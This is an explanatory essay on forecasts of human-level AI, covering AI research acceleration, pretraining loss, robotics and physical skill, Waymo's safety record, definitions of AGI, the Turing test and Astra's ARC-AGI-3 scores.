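Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

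The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason at length, and nobody credited AI assistants for that. Anthropic's progress jumped by about the same amount only in late 2025, perhaps because it benefited from the same training method later. If so, the pace should now stay roughly constant rather than keep rising, as it would if AI were driving it. Data from 2027 should help settle the question.

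A separate METR experiment found more modest results from agents working alone. Volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while people spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent. The agents were competitive on small budgets but fell behind on larger ones. Newer models might do better, but the result suggests that much of the speed-up at Anthropic came from people working with AI rather than AI working alone.

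METR's report nevertheless had a large effect on forecasts. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Five days after the report appeared, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Now all of them thought it likely in 2027. That is a big change to base on one company's results over one year, especially when the plausible range includes almost no acceleration.

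### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported its models' loss on the company's own unpublished code. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 to 47 per cent.

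*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

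This does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. In his comparison of OpenAI's models, reported by ITHome, GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than either but scores 137, less than o3. The models therefore improved a great deal by other means while the loss curve was flat.

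OpenAI attributes the steeper part of the line mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only to a smaller extent to AI's own contributions. The forum user gw (2026) adds in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. A model it trained around March 2026 combined two years of research, so the sudden drop may be a delayed improvement that came all at once. If so, extending the new line into 2027 would be a mistake. Pachocki bases his argument for faster progress on mathematics instead of the line. AI recently brought a rapid series of discoveries there, and he thinks it could conceivably do the same in pretraining as soon as 2027.

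### The latest dates

The forecasts below use different definitions, and several are not medians. The first row comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave his view in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), and Thomas Kwa's estimate comes from METR's notes.

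| Forecaster | Forecast made | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2025 | An AI passes a long Turing test with informed judges who try to expose it | May 2029 |
| Kwa, METR | February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | About 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder: a company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Median mid-2028 |
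| Lifland, AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder, as above | Median mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Mowshowitz, *Quickly, There’s No Time* | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, as above | Under 50% in 2027; something close expected by the end of 2028 |
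| OpenAI, in The Indian Express | Reported November 2026 | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | Target of March 2028 |
| Pachocki, OpenAI | November 2026 | AI brings an avalanche of advances in pretraining | Conceivably 2027 |

Only the Metaculus question is close to Kurzweil's lower threshold, and its forecasters expected a machine to cross it in the year he named. The same page showed an 85 per cent chance that an AI would pass the test in his bet with Kapor before 2030. Most of the other rows are about AI research. A machine could be superhuman at this research and still be unable to do many other jobs, although the forecasters think it would soon learn them.

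This explains only part of the gap between 2027 and 2050, the year the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave for nearly all non-physical work. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to produce the remaining abilities within a few years at most, so they also disagree with the experts about how quickly one milestone leads to the next.

OpenAI's date is a goal, and a company has reasons to set an ambitious one. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasters have estimated when milestones would be reached if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow development, 2027 could pass without a superhuman researcher and the forecast would be neither right nor wrong.

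## 1988 to 2026: robots and physical skill

Most of the latest forecasts concern work that people do at a computer. A machine could fulfil nearly all of them without being able to do a physical task such as changing a bed. Kurzweil expected machines to become intelligent first and acquire bodies later, but some roboticists thought the order should be reversed.

### Does intelligence need a body?

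Rodney Brooks, whose 2017 forecast put human-level machines more than a century away, has argued since the mid-1980s that researchers should build intelligence from the body up. He built his robots at MIT by stacking simple behaviours in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors almost directly, with no central program that reasoned about a map of the world. One layer might steer away from obstacles while another made the robot wander. Brooks recalls in *Peer Review* that one reviewer called his paper on the philosophy behind this approach "an extended, wandering complaint". He pinned the rejections to his office door until a leading journal published a later version in 1991. The original paper had suggested robot vacuum cleaners, and his layered control system led directly to the Roomba.

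Brooks's approach implies that machines should match insects first, then dogs and finally people. It also implies that a program with no experience of the physical world should not get far with language, because nothing would connect its words to the things they describe. In Kurzweil's view, machines could reach human level in language and reasoning first and acquire physical skill later, partly by designing better robots.

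Language models settled much of this in Kurzweil's favour. They learned far more from text than Kapor had expected, while no robot has the all-round competence of a dog. Brooks concedes in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the new models handle language without grounding in real experience. He writes that everyone had expected language to need it, and that he found the result "head spinning".

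Kurzweil's further claim, that intelligence will find its own means of acting, has modest support so far. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for robotics, can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera. But people supplied the arm, and painting a picture requires much less physical skill than nursing or plumbing.

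### Moravec's paradox

Moravec had described this odd order of arrival in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. Michie had made much the same point with his example of a trip to the tobacconist.

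Moravec explained this through evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has given them elaborate systems for both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps 100,000 years old, so evolution has had little time to improve it. People find crossing a room easier than algebra because so much of the brain handles movement unconsciously and so little is adapted to algebra. A programmer has to build both abilities from nothing, and should therefore find algebra easier to mechanise.

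The table compares his explanation with what happened. The dates are approximate, because "good at it" has no exact meaning.

| Ability | Age of the ability | When machines became good at it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 1,500 years | 1997 |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Hundreds of millions of years, as vision | From 2012 |
| Open-ended conversation | Perhaps 100,000 years or more | From 2022 |
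| Research mathematics | A few thousand years | 2025 to 2026 |
| Tidying an unfamiliar home | Hundreds of millions of years, as sight and movement | Not yet reliably |

Moravec's explanation fits chess and housework but not object recognition, which machines became good at before language or mathematics even though vision is far older than either. The amount of data that people had already recorded seems to predict machines' progress better. The internet held billions of photographs and an enormous amount of text, but almost no record of how hard to grip a wet plate. Machines also improve more readily when results are easy to check, as in chess and mathematics.

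The choice of explanation affects forecasts. If physical skill is hard because evolution spent so long on it, it may stay hard for decades. If the main obstacle is missing data, companies can pay people to collect it.

### How robots learn to use their arms

Most current robot-control models learn by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms, and repeats a task lasting 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. At each moment *t*, the system records what the cameras see, oₜ, and the movement the person makes, aₜ. Training then adjusts a neural network *f* to bring its movements closer to the person's. A simple version minimises the total squared error:

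Σ ‖f(oₜ, instruction) − aₜ‖²

Small errors can add up. If the robot grips a cup slightly too low, the next camera image differs from those in the demonstrations, so the next movement is more likely to be wrong. Even without this effect, a robot that succeeds at 99 per cent of steps would complete a 50-step task only about 60 per cent of the time.

Vision-language-action models make imitation more flexible. Engineers start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, then train it on robot demonstrations until it produces movements as well as words. Given the instruction "put the mug in the sink", the model takes in the camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, produces a short burst of movement, then repeats this with new images. It can recognise a mug that was not in the demonstrations, because it has learned about mugs from the internet.

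For walking and balance, engineers rely more on simulation. A virtual robot practises staying upright under simulated physics, using reinforcement learning. Engineers vary the friction and weights so that the learned behaviour also works on a real machine. Cloth and wet dishes are much harder to simulate accurately.

Demonstrations are slow to collect, so in 2025 the American robot makers Figure and Tesla turned to videos of people. Tesla's workers wore helmets and backpacks carrying five cameras while doing jobs such as folding T-shirts. Figure argued that its robots see and move enough like people to learn directly from everyday footage.

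The company Physical Intelligence tested whether such skills carry over to unfamiliar homes. In April 2025 it told wheeled, two-armed robots to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from their training data. They could put dishes in a sink and wipe up spills. Their model, π0.5, had learned from about 400 hours of demonstrations in roughly 100 other homes, along with data from other robots and the internet. In the company's tests, training on that many homes made the model perform nearly as well as one trained in the test home itself, which supports the explanation based on data. However, the robots still made mistakes, and the company often scored them on the share of a job they completed, a more lenient measure than whether they finished it.

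### Driverless cars

Machines have progressed further in driving than in any other everyday physical skill. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026).

Waymo reports that by June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that people driving the same distance in the same areas would have been in 3.77:

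1 − 0.67 / 3.77 = 82 per cent fewer

The reduction is 95 per cent for crashes that cause serious injury or death. The human figure of 3.77 is adjusted for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the 82 per cent reduction would be about 74 per cent.

Waymo has a stake in these results, but outside researchers have found something similar. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction in all crashes serious enough to report to the police ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco. The researchers had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, which companies don't have to publish.

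Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars have had serious trouble. On 5 November 2026, three of them drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 in California. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that California banned the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November and that Waymo suspended freeway rides in all five areas that had them. The company said the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It had already paused freeway rides in May, and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that it recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over similar mistakes.

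Waymo's cars have a much better injury record than human drivers, yet they sometimes fail in situations that a new driver would understand. In May, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a Waymo stopped for an officer who was directing traffic by hand. Passing cars then blocked its view of the officer, and it rolled forward into another vehicle. Most people would assume that the officer was still there and still wanted them to wait.

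Waymo's driverless cars also need human help. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars that reached dark traffic lights asked remote staff to confirm that they could proceed. Requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and the waiting cars blocked junctions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, adds that Waymo pays people about $20 through an app to do minor jobs such as shutting a door that a passenger left open. HLMI, the standard used in the surveys, requires machines to work unaided, so a driverless taxi service that depends on this help does not meet it even for driving.

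Driving is also simpler than housework because a car is controlled with a steering wheel, an accelerator and a brake, and the task is mostly to avoid touching anything. Housework requires handling objects, which people do with hands that each have more than twenty joints.

### Humanoid robots at work

Factories want humanoid robots because they can, in principle, take over a person's workstation without anyone having to rebuild the production line. A few are doing useful work, but Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes most factory deployments as trials. These are two of the best documented:

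| | Figure 02, BMW plant in South Carolina | Kuavo robots, ZhaoFeng factory in China |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Placing metal parts for welding | Loading and unloading wheel-bearing parts |
| Period | 11 months | About a year |
| Running time | Over 1,250 hours | About 1,000 hours |
| Parts handled | 90,000 | Over 60,000 |
| Time per part | About 50 seconds on average | 35 to 40 seconds per loading cycle |

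The BMW figures come from a Czech report, Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. According to the report, the robot did one operation in an area prepared for it, while the people around it moved between tasks and dealt with anything unusual. In June 2026 BMW brought in a newer model, Figure 03, for the less predictable job of taking mixed parts out of large containers and arranging them on trolleys in the right order.

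A skilled worker at ZhaoFeng loads a part in about 15 seconds, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. At that rate, one worker could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, or a little over six 40-hour weeks, while about a dozen robots took a year. Slower loading explains only part of the gap. A robot that takes 37.5 seconds per part but runs day and night would load as many parts in a day as a person does in 9.6 hours, which is longer than a normal shift. The robots fell far short of that because their total running time was too short.

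Their success rate was above 98 per cent, but a robot that completes 96 cycles an hour and fails on 2 per cent of them makes about two mistakes an hour, and somebody may have to deal with each one. Reaching that level took some 15,000 practice grasps, partly because oil on the parts or the floor, changing light and passing workers caused problems that had not arisen in the laboratory. City News Service expects it to be at least another eight years before humanoids take on skilled car-factory work such as welding or assembling wiring.

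Sellers (2026) notes in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms. Sales figures can therefore make them seem more established than they are. City News Service expects Chinese shipments of humanoids to rise from about 18,000 in 2025 to 62,500 in 2026. By comparison, about five million industrial robots of all kinds work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026). Most of them repeat a fixed job faster and more cheaply than a humanoid could.

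Hindustan Times reports that the average price of a humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree fell by 72 per cent between 2023 and 2025, to 166,400 yuan (roughly $23,000). Cheaper robots are easier to experiment with, but Centrum.cz found no public evidence that any humanoid on a production line had paid for itself.

### Is touch the missing ingredient?

Brooks expects the dexterity of robots in regular use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. He argues mainly that companies are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers already had good ways to capture and represent them. Telephone engineers, for instance, had worked out which parts of a sound signal a listener needs. Nobody has a comparable technology for recording touch and playing it back.

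Human hands depend heavily on touch. Each hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure in its hairless skin, including roughly 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. A video of her first attempt would record how her fingers moved, but not the pressures that guided them.

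She did eventually light the match, however, so fingertip touch was extremely useful but not essential. Surgeons also stitched tissue for years using remote-controlled instruments that gave them almost no sense of touch. Brooks could reply that the woman could still feel forces in her muscles, and that she and the surgeons had learned to use their hands with a full sense of touch. A robot trained only on video has never had information about touch or force.

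The companies' best reply is to show what robots can do without a humanlike sense of touch. Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed fifteen tasks that an eight-year-old can do but that he thought would be hard for a humanoid. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence took robots equipped with cameras and simple two-fingered grippers and trained them on several of these tasks. The robots washed a greasy frying pan and turned a sock inside out, though they did not succeed every time. These results are evidence against the idea that robots need a humanlike sense of touch to be usefully dexterous.

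Companies can also add touch. Figure 03, which Figure announced weeks after Brooks published his argument, has touch sensors in its fingertips. Researchers at MIT have built a glove-like device that lets a person control a robot hand while the hand records what it touches. If Brooks is right about the missing data, such devices are a way to collect it.

Hindustan Times says that the best robot hands already match or surpass human dexterity. Brooks says nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Both could be true, because a hand can be dexterous in a laboratory but wear out on a production line. Touch may matter most for reliability, since a robot that feels a part slipping can tighten its grip before dropping it.

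### Brooks's predictions

Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and reviews them regularly, most recently in mid-2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A robot helps elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | Not before 2028 | Already counted as correct |
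| Robots carry packages from a vehicle into a house, in regular use | Not before 2028 | Already counted as correct |
| A robot can get around almost any US home | Laboratory demonstration not before 2026; expensive product not before 2030 | No demonstration yet |
| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | 2030 to 2040 | Open |
| A driverless taxi picks up and drops off anywhere within part of a major US city | Not before 2032 | Open |
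| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | Not before 2048 | Open |

His record on robots is good. In 2018 many people expected far more progress, but he correctly predicted that homes and elderly care would be difficult. Some of his own hopes were too high. In IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017), he expected most baby boomers to have robotic devices at home within twenty years to help them stay independent. He now says nobody has solidly demonstrated even one of the physical care tasks on his list.

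But "not before" predictions have the usual advantage of sceptics' forecasts, and Brooks judges his own. Most passengers would say that Waymo already offers the taxi service he predicted would not arrive before 2032. He leaves that prediction open because he meant cars that drive without human help, and Waymo has remote staff. The distinction is real, but a stricter judge would count the prediction as wrong, just as outside volunteers graded Kurzweil's predictions more harshly than he did. Brooks also co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he could benefit commercially from doubts about humanoids.

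Some humanoid makers share those doubts. Brooks cites a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report in which several of their leaders said the machines were overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed hand-held computer of the 1990s. He said the idea was right but the technology was not ready. Others are far more confident. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told Hindustan Times that in less than two years robots would be able to assemble copies of themselves.

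### Physical work and the date of strong AI

If a definition of strong AI includes physical work, machines must be able to do even the hardest manual job to meet it. A system that excels at mathematics but can't help somebody out of a bath would fall short. Under a definition like HLMI, strong AI has not arrived, and it looks very unlikely to arrive by 2029 unless robots improve much faster than they have so far. A definition limited to mental work could be met years earlier.

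Better AI should shorten the gap, because it can design robot parts, write control software and run simulations. But the ZhaoFeng robots needed practice on a real factory floor, and smarter AI would still have needed some of it. Updates can also be slow when safety is at stake. Waymo finished sending its fleet a fix for the hand-signal problem in early November, six months after the crash.

The robots would then have to be manufactured. Brooks mentions a company head who expects humanoids in 10 per cent of American households by 2030, which would be about 13 million robots. Chinese shipments of humanoids are on course to grow about 3.5-fold in 2026. If they kept growing at that rate through 2030, the total shipped from 2026 to 2030 would reach 13 million, so the forecast would come true only if almost all of them went to American homes and were still working in 2030.

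Language models spread quickly because hundreds of millions of people already owned a phone or computer that could access them. Apart from specialised machines, no comparable stock of equipment exists for physical work. AI can affect factories and hospitals sooner by planning work for people to carry out than by doing the manual work itself, which requires a robot at each site.

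## 2023 to 2026: the dispute over whether human-level AI has arrived

Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work, and by some of them machines have already reached the human level. In 2023 Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig announced that AGI had arrived. Musser explains that they based this claim on the ability of the language models of the time to do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. In February 2026 four academics argued in *Nature* that AGI was here. That September, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia said much the same after the release of the model GPT-6 Astra. Critics replied that these claims relied on weak definitions or on none, and that models with high test scores still did a lot of unreliable work.

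### Definitions by work, level and ability

In its charter, OpenAI reserves the term AGI for systems that work with a high degree of autonomy and do better than people at "most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must both be good at many kinds of work and do them without a person directing every step.

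Whether an AI meets the definition depends on how people count "most". An economy might have 50 desk workers who earn $80,000 a year and 50 manual workers who earn $40,000, all working the same hours. An AI that outperformed people at 80 per cent of the desk work and none of the manual work would cover 53 per cent of all work by pay but only 40 per cent by hours, so it would be AGI only if work were counted by pay. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that economic value also depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. Caring for a sick parent at home would not count, because nobody pays for it.

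Google DeepMind's 2023 scheme grades performance and generality separately, so it has no single threshold. Its "Emerging" level is for systems that equal or slightly beat an unskilled person, and DeepMind placed the ChatGPT of 2023 there. The next level, "Competent", requires the performance of the median skilled adult. Rating a newer model Competent would require results for most of the tasks that people do, and no set of tests covers them. In March 2026, DeepMind researchers, including Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, proposed a more systematic approach. Fortune (2026) reports that they listed ten faculties, including perception, memory, attention and social cognition, and wanted to test AI systems on all ten.

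*A Definition of AGI* also scores AI systems on ten abilities, using a well-educated adult as the standard. Each ability is worth 10 per cent of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from decades of human test results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), one standard version of the theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones.

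| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

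The total rose by 30 points in the 29 months between the two releases. At that pace a model would reach 100 per cent around the start of 2029, but two models are a poor basis for a trend, and the score for storing memories did not change.

The psychology also leaves several choices to whoever applies it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists among them the weights, the treatment of memory and the rule for combining the scores. Because *A Definition of AGI* adds the scores, a system that could never store a new long-term memory might still reach 90 per cent. If it multiplied them, GPT-5 would score zero overall. Multiplying is too harsh for most purposes, but it better reflects how an employer would see a worker who forgot everything overnight.

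### GPT-4.5 and the Turing test

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published the best-known recent Turing test. Each judge held two text conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and after five minutes had to say which was the person. The judges were students and paid online participants. The machines were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, Meta's LLaMa 3.1 and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple hand-written rules.

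They gave two of the models a persona prompt telling them to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human.

| System | With the persona | Without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMa 3.1 (405B) | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | Not tested | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Not tested | 21% |

When judges compared GPT-4.5, playing a persona, with a real person, they correctly identified the human in 27 per cent of trials, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

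The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, so the result measures acting as well as general ability. Acting has always been part of the test, since the man in Turing's original game had to pass for a woman. But people wrote the persona prompt, and the model did much worse when it had to work out for itself how to seem human. ELIZA, the baseline, understands nothing yet fooled nearly a quarter of its judges, so some of any machine's success comes from judges who ask easy questions.

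GPT-4.5 passed the 30 per cent mark in Turing's forecast even without the persona, about 25 years late.

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor is much harder to win. The interviews last two hours, and at least two of three judges must take the machine for a person. If the machine has an independent chance *p* of fooling each judge, its chance of fooling at least two is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

This gives 82 per cent if *p* is 0.73 and 30 per cent if *p* is 0.36. Both figures overstate GPT-4.5's chances, because in two hours a judge can return to earlier answers and look for contradictions, and short, shy replies would begin to seem evasive. The machine also has to pass the ranking test.

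The bet is still open. Under Kurzweil's published rules, he or another committee member can call for a test before 2029 if they raise the money, and the final test is in 2029. Each session has at least three trials. The rules define a human as someone whose intelligence has not been enhanced by a machine, even externally, which seems to bar judges from consulting an AI about the transcripts. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) had attracted 525 forecasters by October 2025, when it showed the 85 per cent chance of a Kurzweil win mentioned earlier.

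### The argument in *Nature*

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes. Two of the four authors are philosophers, and the others work in computer science and linguistics. Their evidence, as quoted in Briefly's article of the same title, starts with a Turing test in which GPT-4.5 was judged to be human 73 per cent of the time. They add that readers preferred some literary texts by language models to texts by expert writers. They also cite models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, helped mathematicians to prove theorems and proposed scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

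Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent machines exist, provided that people compare them fairly and without bias towards human ways of thinking. Fairness matters most, because a person who fails a physics exam or misremembers a date is still considered generally intelligent, so the same failures should not disqualify a machine.

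*Nature* also published a short reply, which Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expanded in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argued that AGI had originally meant robust, flexible competence in unfamiliar situations, and that Chen and colleagues had replaced this with success on tests. Companies can train a model for a test, so a good score may not carry over to slightly different problems. The Turing test had misled people before. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled a third of its judges by posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose age and second-language English excused his odd answers. GPT-4.5's persona gave it a similar excuse, though GPT-4.5 can do much more than chat.

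They also argued that different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including ones they had never seen, yet nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly. In a more recent study, language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

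Both examples are better arguments for tougher tests than for a search for the right inner process. A pigeon's limits become obvious when it faces a different kind of task, and researchers could observe the models' overconfidence. If a machine behaved as flexibly and cautiously as a sensible person in every new situation, it would be hard to say what general ability it lacked, although Searle's question about understanding would remain.

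A blog reply, *Turing cycles* (2026), objects to the question itself, arguing that human-level intelligence is a mix of related abilities, so the answer can be yes in one sense and no in another. Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, is an example. He still scored above average on intelligence tests, and Chen and colleagues could fairly call him generally intelligent, but he needed care for the rest of his life. Someone who asks whether machines can think and someone who asks whether they can take over a job may therefore need different answers about the same model.

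### Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, called the model the most intelligent in the world, but Business Standard notes that the company made no formal claim of AGI. Earlier that year, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described himself as "70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that at the launch briefing Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI.

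OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also said it was "sort of" here or at least close.

On 6 September, Jensen Huang of Nvidia posted that AGI had arrived. He had also said so in March, when he defined AGI as an AI that could create a billion-dollar company, even a short-lived one. He said 100,000 such agents had no chance of building Nvidia. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that his September post did not mention the March definition. The technology analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that Astra's ability to build such a company would remain hypothetical until someone saw one.

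Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had co-written the reply in *Nature*, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive. Huang did, since OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said that OpenAI needed to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. These incentives are good reasons to check the claims, but they don't make them false. The bigger problem, which AGI Society identified, is that neither man said what definition or test he was using.

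The society therefore compared Astra with tests researchers had already proposed. These included Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; the robot student test, in which a machine has to earn a degree alongside people; and Nils Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs that people are paid to do. For Turing's game, the society could cite only results from earlier GPT models. It found evidence of general ability in several areas, but in others it found nothing that tested Astra directly. It also found no test that the field as a whole accepts.

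Goertzel, who had helped make "AGI" the standard term, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objected to the amount of text and computing power that such models need. He thought a truly intelligent machine would learn better than people do from much less reading. This is a reasonable goal for researchers but a strange requirement for human-level ability, because it concerns how a machine got its skills and not what it can do.

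### One model, two scores

OpenAI's most striking evidence was Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan their moves. People can solve every game. Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test earlier in 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent.

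ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains why Astra has two scores. In the standard set-up, the model can pass notes of its own choosing from one move to the next, but it loses the rest of its reasoning. In the other, a "provider adapter" preserves the reasoning and compresses the record when it gets long. The foundation ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
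|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Astra cost less to run at higher reasoning effort because it finished the games in fewer moves. Raising the effort from medium to maximum also added 24 points to its standard score, but made almost no difference with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and no reasoning effort. Retaining what it had already worked out helped Astra far more than thinking harder about each move.

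The adapter lets Astra remember what happened a moment ago, as every human player can. The 99.9 per cent score is therefore the better measure of whether a machine can play these games as well as people, while the standard score is better for comparing models. Many news reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's figure came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7 per cent in that set-up, which is still a very large improvement.

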